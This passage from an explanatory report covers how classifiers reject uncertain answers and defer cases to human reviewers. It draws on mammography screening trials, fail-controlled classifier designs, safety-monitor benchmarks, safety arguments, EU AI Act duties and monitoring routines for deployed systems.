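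In another test, the mammography AI was less accurate on an unfamiliar US population. After the researchers refitted only the deferral rule on local cases, the combination again beat both the AI alone and the single radiologist who normally reads each mammogram there. In the British data, CoDoC was not given the women's ages but still deferred more often for those over 70, on whom the AI did worse. This recovered much of the specificity the AI had lost for them, but not enough to surpass the radiologist.

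All of these results come from simulations. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, state that the research used historic data and did not take place in clinics. The radiologists had given their opinions during ordinary work, on the usual mix of patients. A radiologist who sees only the cases an AI has declined might read them more carefully or start to suspect cancer too readily.

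Smaller studies also suggest that people and models can complement each other. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring of the liver. The combined system needed a radiologist for only 8% to 26% of patients. In an older study, *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a group of radiologists decided low-confidence pneumonia cases together. The combination was more accurate than the radiologists or the models alone, and the model handled more than half the cases.

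### PRAIM: confidence in routine screening

The largest real-world test, known as PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests.

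The AI, a commercial product from the company Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared an alert called the safety net, which appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the images unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI gave no advice on the doubtful cases in between, where its confidence was lower. Radiologists still read every examination, so PRAIM combined elements of advice and referral without automating any decisions.

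| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rate was 2.5% lower, which could be due to chance. The adjustment reversed the direction of the recall difference, since the raw recall rate was higher with AI.

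Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and they could already see the "normal" tag in their worklist. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, there were more cancers to find among the examinations read without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. Their comparison accounted for which radiologists had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal, and it gave the most weight to radiologists who often read both with and without the AI software.

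A placebo analysis, in which there should have been no effect, found a difference of 0.8%. That is encouraging, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias. The correction also treats all examinations without a "normal" tag alike, although some look far more suspicious than others. Some of the paper's authors worked for Vara. The results support the claim that the system helped, but a randomised trial would give a more reliable estimate of how much.

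The safety net produced the most direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their judgement after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses were 12% of all cancers detected with AI, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the dismissed alerts.

Among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal in its group, radiologists also recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues later calculated that if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, and the detection rate still 16.7% higher. But the calculation could not include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed, because these appear only later.

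### Trials that reduced the reading

The MASAI trial in Sweden did follow women long enough to count those later cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images and helped them find suspicious areas. With the AI, the radiologists' workload fell by 44%, and they detected 29% more cancers without more false positives.

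ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that, over two years, women in the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 (about 82 women), compared with 1.76 (about 93 women) in the other group. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next appointment, so they include the ones that screening missed. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial found no sign that screening missed more cancers with a single reading. At least one radiologist still looked at every examination.

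A Spanish trial went further by testing a method in which no radiologist read the low-risk cases. According to cancer.fr, 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed in parallel by standard double reading and by this method, in which an AI passed low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Workload was 63.6% lower with the AI. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by almost as much. Because radiologists used AI support on the remaining cases, these totals do not show the effect of automating the low-risk ones alone.

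How much the AI reduces radiologists' workload depends on how many cases it can read. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI in Aberdeen did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its permitted uses. A software fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. Radiologists have to read these cases as well as the doubtful ones, so a clinic that plans its staffing from the rejection rate alone will have too few people.

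A threshold may also refer too many or too few cases at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where the scores had shifted enough that the thresholds needed recalibration. If such a shift raised referrals from 2,000 to 2,800 and staff hours stayed the same, reviewers would have 29% less time for each case.

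### What to tell the reviewer

A reviewer needs to know whether the classifier rejected a case as ambiguous or as an outlier, because the two need different responses. A confidence score of 0.55 alone does not distinguish between them.

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, propose a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the input that would have made the classifier answer. Formally, if x is the rejected input, r is the confidence score and θ is the threshold, the method looks for an input x′ that minimises

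Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

Adding up the absolute changes favours solutions that alter only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to read. For RelSim, the method solves one optimisation problem for each prototype and keeps the solution with the smallest total change. These problems are convex, so a computer can solve them quickly. A score based on estimated probabilities leads to a harder problem. The proposed approximation for it always gives a valid explanation, but not always the smallest one.

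Such explanations can distinguish the inputs at 0.01 and 100 in the earlier RelSim example, which have the same score. With the threshold at 0.8, the accepted range for the positive class is 0.5 to 2. For the input at 0.01, the explanation is "the classifier would have answered if this value were 0.49 higher", which suggests a borderline case. For the input at 100, it is "the classifier would have answered if this value were 98 lower", which suggests an outlier or a typing error.

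Such an explanation describes the classifier's rule rather than the disease. If a patient's case would have passed with a lower hormone level, the reviewer has a reason to repeat the measurement, but no reason to think that lowering the hormone would help the patient. Several changes may be equally small, and the resulting combination of values may be medically impossible. If the score uses a learned metric that ignores a feature, the explanation will always omit that feature too, however strange its value is.

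Reviewers may also want the classifier's own label, which was right on 82.5% of rejected cases in the earlier example. But showing it at the start can influence the reviewer, a risk that *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* also mentions. A possible compromise, based on PRAIM's safety net, is to have the reviewer decide first and show the system's label only if the two disagree.

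Suppose reviewers make 240 errors on the 2,000 rejected cases, the task has two classes, and reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's. The classifier would disagree with the reviewers on 198 of those errors and make the same error on the other 42. It would also wrongly disagree with 308 correct decisions. Sending all 506 disagreements to a second reviewer would give that reviewer a chance to correct most of the errors, but would require about a quarter more readings. In practice the errors are likely to overlap more, which makes this check less effective.

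### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of practice

The benefit of referral depends on reviewers staying as accurate as they were when measured. If fatigue raises their error rate on the rejected cases from 12% to 18%, total errors in the example rise from 390 to 510, more than with the classifier alone. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, a review, warns that AI alerts interrupt doctors' work and lead to errors, and that doctors who are overloaded and tired from making decisions may find confidence figures hard to use. Collecting referrals for a scheduled session avoids some of the interruptions when cases can wait.

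Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is a particular risk with advice because agreeing takes less effort than checking. Eisemann and colleagues argue that the safety net limits this bias because it appears only after the radiologist has made their own judgement. They also suggest that a bias towards accepting the "normal" tag may help by discouraging unnecessary recalls.

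PRAIM's published counts allow a rough check of whether tagging an examination as normal makes radiologists less attentive. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, which may be sensible because the tagged images are easier. However, among tagged examinations, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group without AI, as one would expect if the tag made them less attentive. But they also recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest that they cleared these cases without proper review. The comparison involves only 45 cancers and does not adjust for differences between the radiologists, so it cannot establish whether the tag reduced their attention.

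Loss of practice would take longer to appear than most trials last. A reviewer who used to read 10,000 cases a year and now reads 2,000 sees fewer cases of every kind and almost no typical ones. The reviewer may become better at difficult cases or lose the sense of what is normal. PRAIM covered the period when radiologists were still learning to use the software, and Eisemann and colleagues note that the radiologists' behaviour may change as they get used to it.

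A clinic can guard against all three problems by mixing some accepted cases, unmarked, into the reviewers' work. Adding 200 of the 8,000 accepted cases to the 2,000 rejected ones increases the workload by 10%. The added cases ensure that reviewers still see typical cases, and they can reveal errors in the automated answers. A random sample of 200 would contain about four such errors. The clinic can also include cases with a known diagnosis and track how often reviewers get them wrong. These should be about as difficult as the rejected cases, because a tired reviewer may still recognise an obvious melanoma.

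## Using confidence in a safety-critical system

Rejecting a classifier's answer makes a system safer only if the system then does something safer than acting on that answer. A photograph of a mole can wait for a doctor, but a decision about what is ahead of a moving car can't wait, because the car keeps travelling.

Putting rejected cases in a queue is safe only if someone reviews them in time. Suppose a classifier rejects 60 photographs a day and the doctors have time to review 50. After 20 working days, 200 cases are waiting, and a new one waits four working days. That delay is acceptable for a photograph of a mole but not for a brain scan after a suspected stroke. A clinic therefore needs a limit on the wait and a plan for when the wait exceeds it.

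In transport, the right response to a rejected input depends on the task and the vehicle. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. A car that can't classify a traffic sign can try again on the next image, as long as there is still time to brake. If a pedestrian detector rejects an image, the car probably has to brake hard at once. Railway components exchange signals at regular intervals, and the system treats a component that stays silent for several cycles as faulty, so repeated rejections lead to a safe stop. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it has to carry on without the classifier's answer.

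Emergency braking is itself dangerous, so the car can't brake at every rejection. If a camera takes ten images a second and the classifier needlessly rejects 1% of them, the car would brake every ten seconds on average. Requiring three rejections in a row would reduce this to about once in 28 hours if rejections were independent, but low sun can cause a run of rejections by spoiling every image for several seconds. Waiting for the two extra images also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

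The response also has to suit the cause. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), point out that a backup sensor can help when a camera is faulty. If an object belongs to none of the model's classes, the response should not depend on getting a better label. For example, a car whose model has no class for dogs still has to avoid a dog in front of it.

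### Fail-controlled classifiers

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) defines a fail-controlled classifier as a component that answers correctly, answers wrongly or omits the answer. It consists of an ordinary classifier and a monitor that decides when to omit an answer. Ideally, the monitor omits all the wrong answers and no others. The rest of the system can detect a missing answer and respond to it, but it cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one.

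Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and its monitor rejects 120 answers, 80 of them wrong:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| Rejected | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The monitor's catch rate, the share of errors it turns into omissions, is 80%. The cost is 40 lost correct answers, or 4% of all inputs. In general,

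correct answers lost = rejections − (errors before − errors still accepted)

In the terms used earlier, coverage is 88%, selective risk is 20/880, or 2.3%, and generalised risk is 2%. Ferreira and colleagues also recommend judging monitors by how many errors they catch rather than how many outliers they flag, but the catch rate alone is a poor measure because a monitor that rejects everything catches every error.

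### Nine ways to build one

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine designs, most of them adapted from older methods for building reliable software and hardware.

| Design | When it omits the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | A built-in measure, such as distance from the boundary, is too low | Standard software libraries rarely provide one |
| Watchdog timer | The calculation takes unusually long or short | Misses most errors, and needs new limits on new hardware |
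| Input check | The input looks damaged or unfamiliar | Rejects odd inputs that the classifier would have handled |
| Output check | The highest probability is too low, or the entropy too high | Misses confident errors |
| Safety wrapper | Any of several checks before, during or after classification fails | Adds up the false rejections of all its checks |
| Recovery blocks | Every classifier in a sequence declines to answer | Can be slow, because the classifiers run one after another |
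| Voting | Too few classifiers agree | Runs every classifier on every input |
| Weighted voting | As in voting, but more reliable classifiers count for more | Someone has to choose the weights |
| Stacking | A further classifier, which receives the others' answers and scores, declines | Needs the most computation |

In recovery blocks, a cautious classifier that rejects many cases and makes few errors should come first, followed by more lenient ones. If the last classifier never rejects a case, the system always gives an answer. Khokhar and colleagues tested a version that ended with a decision tree that always reported 100% confidence. The tree answered every case the others had rejected, which removed the benefit of fail-controlled design.

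### The 2025 experiments

Khokhar and colleagues tested input checks, output checks and safety wrappers that combined the two. In some tests, five common classifiers had to tell normal operation from a problem, using three collections of measurements on network attacks, software errors and equipment failures. In others, four neural networks classified photographs of flowers, faces and food. To simulate unexpected inputs, the researchers left some kinds of attack, error and failure out of the training data and included them in the test data, where they made up 8% to 20% of the total. They also altered a fifth of the test photographs, for example by rotating them or adding noise.

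The output check rejected any answer with a probability below 0.8. The table gives results for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. One row gives results for logistic regression, a simpler model with a straight decision boundary. All figures except the catch rate are shares of all inputs.

| Data and classifier | Monitor | Errors before | Errors still accepted | Catch rate | Correct answers lost |
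|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures, forest | Input check | 12.6% | 0.0% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| Equipment failures, forest | Output check | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Software errors, forest | Input check | 6.2% | 1.8% | 70% | 2.2% |
| Software errors, forest | Output check | 6.2% | 5.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Software errors, forest | Both | 6.2% | 1.4% | 78% | 4.4% |
| Network attacks, forest | Input check | 12.3% | 2.6% | 79% | 12% |
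| Network attacks, logistic regression | Output check | 24.5% | 1.7% | 93% | 39% |

The forest made almost all of its errors on the equipment data with high confidence, so the output check, with its threshold of 0.8, missed them. The withheld failure made up about 12% of the test data, close to the forest's error rate of 12.6%, so the forest probably classified most of these failures as normal operation. On network attacks, the same threshold caught 93% of logistic regression's errors but also rejected more than half of its correct answers. Each classifier therefore needs its own threshold. Khokhar and colleagues chose 0.8 after looking at the experimental results, so those results may overstate how well it works.

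The input check may also be less reliable on new equipment failures than its test results suggest. The check was a supervised classifier, which normally learns from labelled examples of inputs to accept and to reject. The paper does not specify where the examples to reject came from. If they included the withheld failure, the test was much easier than detecting a new failure in use.

On photographs, the output check was more useful than the input check. Averaged over the three collections, the network DenseNet with an input check rejected 3% of the images and accepted wrong answers on 18%. With an output check, it rejected 33% and accepted wrong answers on 5%, but the share of images it answered correctly fell from 79% to 62%. These averages don't fit a separate test on altered images alone, in which the input check rejected between 83% and 99% of them. If a fifth of the images were altered,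 the input check should have rejected at least 16% of the whole test set, not 3%. Either the two results come from different test sets or one of them is wrong.

Among the designs that combine several classifiers, voting accepted the fewest errors overall. Stacking was the only design that increased the number of correct answers. It learned that inputs rejected by the other classifiers are probably problems, so it classified them as "problem" instead of giving no answer. This works only when there are two classes and one covers everything abnormal. It wouldn't work for food photographs, for example, because a rejected photograph could show any of ten dishes.

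### The 2026 benchmark

A developer who buys a classifier often can't inspect or retrain it. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a monitor for such cases. It needs only the classifier's inputs and probabilities, the ability to run the classifier on further inputs, and labelled data for setting up its checks.

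SPROUT computes up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Some are familiar, such as the highest probability and the entropy. Others test whether separately trained classifiers agree with the answer, whether the classifier gives similar inputs the same label, or how well a network trained to reproduce normal inputs can reproduce this one. A second model uses these values to accept or reject the answer. Because it uses only the uncertainty measures and not the original data, a developer can train it on some tasks and use it on others.

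The benchmark covers 31 datasets of measurements, including network traffic, attempts to fool fingerprint readers, and records of failing hard disks, and 4 image datasets. It includes nine supervised classifiers, eight unsupervised anomaly detectors, and six image networks. For the supervised classifiers, the researchers trained SPROUT's decision model on 26 datasets and tested it on the other 5, and repeated this with five different selections.

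SPROUT did best with logistic regression on a collection of network attacks. The classifier made errors on 22.63% of inputs, and SPROUT caught all of them. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of inputs, so it lost a correct answer on only about one input in 10,000. On the food photographs, it caught 80% of the errors made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, reducing them from 16.7% to 3.3% of images. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10 but few on the flowers and faces. For the classifiers that learn without labels, it caught at least half of the errors. The paper gives most results only as bar charts, so there are few exact figures for lost correct answers.

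SPROUT's success with logistic regression is less impressive than it looks, because SPROUT contains stronger classifiers than the one it monitors. In the version for measurements, agreement with other classifiers accounted for 87% of the total importance of the decision model's inputs, by a standard importance score, while the highest probability and the entropy together accounted for 6%. If a strong classifier can show when a weak one is wrong, the developer could use the strong one instead. The benchmark compares each classifier with and without SPROUT, but it would be more useful to compare SPROUT with the best available classifier, using a threshold on that classifier's own confidence, at the same coverage.

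The checks also take time. SPROUT made classification four to five times slower, which matters little for overnight analysis of hard disks but can rule out using SPROUT in a vehicle.

### What a safety argument may claim

A safety argument is a documented case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A monitor's catch rate can be used as evidence in that case, but it is often estimated from very few errors. Suppose a classifier makes 30 errors on 1,500 test cases and its monitor catches 27 of them. The observed catch rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 98%. With an error rate of 2%, the share of inputs with an accepted error could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.53%, and the 2% is also an estimate.

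The developer can avoid combining two uncertain figures by counting accepted errors directly. The system accepted 3 errors in 1,500 cases, or 0.2%, and the exact bound described earlier puts the true share below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The developer can therefore claim that, on cases like those in the test and at this threshold, the system gives a wrong answer on at most 0.5% of inputs. The test does not justify claiming 0.2%, or applying the 0.5% limit to a new camera or a new group of patients. The claim is also invalid if the developer used the same 1,500 cases to choose the threshold.

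The argument has to include the response to rejections as well. In a simple model,

probability of harm = accepted errors + rejections × probability that the response fails

Suppose the system accepts errors on 0.2% of inputs and rejects 5%, and the response to a rejection fails 2% of the time, perhaps because a driver takes over too late. The total failure rate is 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.3%. A stricter threshold might halve the accepted errors to 0.1% but raise rejections to 15%. The total would then be 0.1% + 0.3% = 0.4%, so the stricter threshold would make the system more dangerous. Both totals treat every accepted error as harmful, which is pessimistic. Developers should therefore test the response as thoroughly as the classifier, for example by forcing rejections on a test track and measuring how often the car stops safely.

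It also helps to state the safety goal in terms that a monitor can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. The designer can turn this into a rule that the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser, must exceed the braking distance. With a camera image, finding the person is itself the classifier's task, so such a rule is much harder to write and a confidence score can't replace the laser.

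### Why a monitor is rarely independent

A classifier and its monitor can fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their failure rates, as safety engineers do for duplicated hardware, can underestimate how often both fail. If each fails on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.01%. But if half of the failures are shared, both fail on 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times as often.

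In the 2025 image tests, the overlap was large even though the two networks, DenseNet and InceptionV3, have different designs. With an output check, DenseNet accepted errors on 5.1% of images and InceptionV3 on 6.5%. If these errors were independent and the error rates were similar in all three collections, both networks would have accepted an error on about 0.3% of images. They both did so on about 4%, so most of the errors that got past one network's check also got past the other's.

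Both networks had started from ImageNet weights and then trained on the same photographs. A monitor trained on the classifier's data can repeat the classifier's mistakes, as in the earlier example of the wrongly labelled tumours. Some inputs are also hard for any model, so even separate training data do not guarantee independent errors.

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the model, from external ones, which run separately. An external monitor is easier to replace and to test on its own, but it can still make the same errors as the model. SPROUT is external, but it trains its checking classifiers on data from the same source as the main classifier's training data. The robot's laser is more likely to err independently because it is a different sensor and uses no training data, but dense fog can affect both a laser and a camera.

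A safety argument can still count the benefit of a monitor that is not independent of the classifier. It has to use the measured share of the classifier's errors that the monitor catches, or the number of errors the monitor accepts, instead of multiplying their failure rates. The measurement has to include conditions in which the classifier and monitor are both likely to fail, such as fog, night and unfamiliar patients.

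### Binding rules

The main binding rules on this subject are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Three articles bear on confidence:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measures used, and known circumstances that can affect it. The information must also enable users to interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and bring the system to a safe stop.
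- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness.

As adopted in 2024, none of these articles requires a confidence score for each answer or sets a limit on calibration error. A developer could comply without a reject option, but a tested one is useful evidence of compliance with all three.

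These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text, the regulation came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

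Road vehicles, trains and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 13 to 15 do not apply to them directly. Similar requirements have to come through the laws for each sector. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into Section B too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

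### Standards and guidance

Most documents that cover uncertainty in more detail are voluntary. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification from 2024, gives guidelines for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including hazards caused by inadequate model output. Neither is law, but a carmaker can make either one binding on a supplier by contract.

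In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. One of its objectives is that a system should be able to indicate how reliable its output is. The guidance is advisory, and applicants must still satisfy the binding certification rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

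In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes a 67-page draft that covers the whole life of a device, including its user interface, risks and data. In early 2026, the final version was on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance. The agency has finished a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), about planned changes to AI models. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that a predetermined change control plan describes which changes the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The firm also quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", but the duty to get a device authorised comes from law.

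### An operating routine

Test results describe the system as it was on the day of the test, so the operator has to check regularly that they still hold.

The operator should log every case, including the ones the classifier answers. A useful record contains the time, the site or device, the versions of the model and the threshold, the predicted label, the original scores, the corrected probability and the response to any rejection. When the true label arrives, perhaps months later, the operator adds it. A developer can use the original scores to work out which cases would have been accepted at another threshold, which is impossible if the log contains only "accepted".

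The operator should run the random check of confident answers described earlier every week or month. Complaints and obvious failures can't replace it because they are a biased sample of the errors. For a rare class, the operator can sample more heavily from the cases where a miss is most likely, such as patients with a family history of melanoma, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

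The operator should track the rejection rate daily, separately for each site and device. If nine of ten equally sized clinics reject 10% of their cases and the tenth rejects 30%, the overall rate is only 12%, and the problem at the tenth could go unnoticed. The operator should also watch for sudden falls. If a software update rounds most confidence scores up to 1, the system rejects almost no cases and appears to have improved. The operator should decide in advance which changes trigger an investigation, which require switching off automatic answers, and who has the authority to switch them off.

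After every change to the model, the developer has to refit the correction and retest the threshold, even if accuracy has improved. For example, an old model might answer 80% of cases at a threshold of 0.95, while a more confident new model might answer 92%. The extra 12% are cases that the old system sent to people, and the old test results provide no evidence about them. An update by an outside supplier can have the same effect as retraining. Before switching, the developer can run the new version on recent logged inputs without acting on its answers, and have people check the cases that only the new version would accept. If too many of those answers are wrong, the old version should stay in use until the developer has found a threshold that works for the new one.
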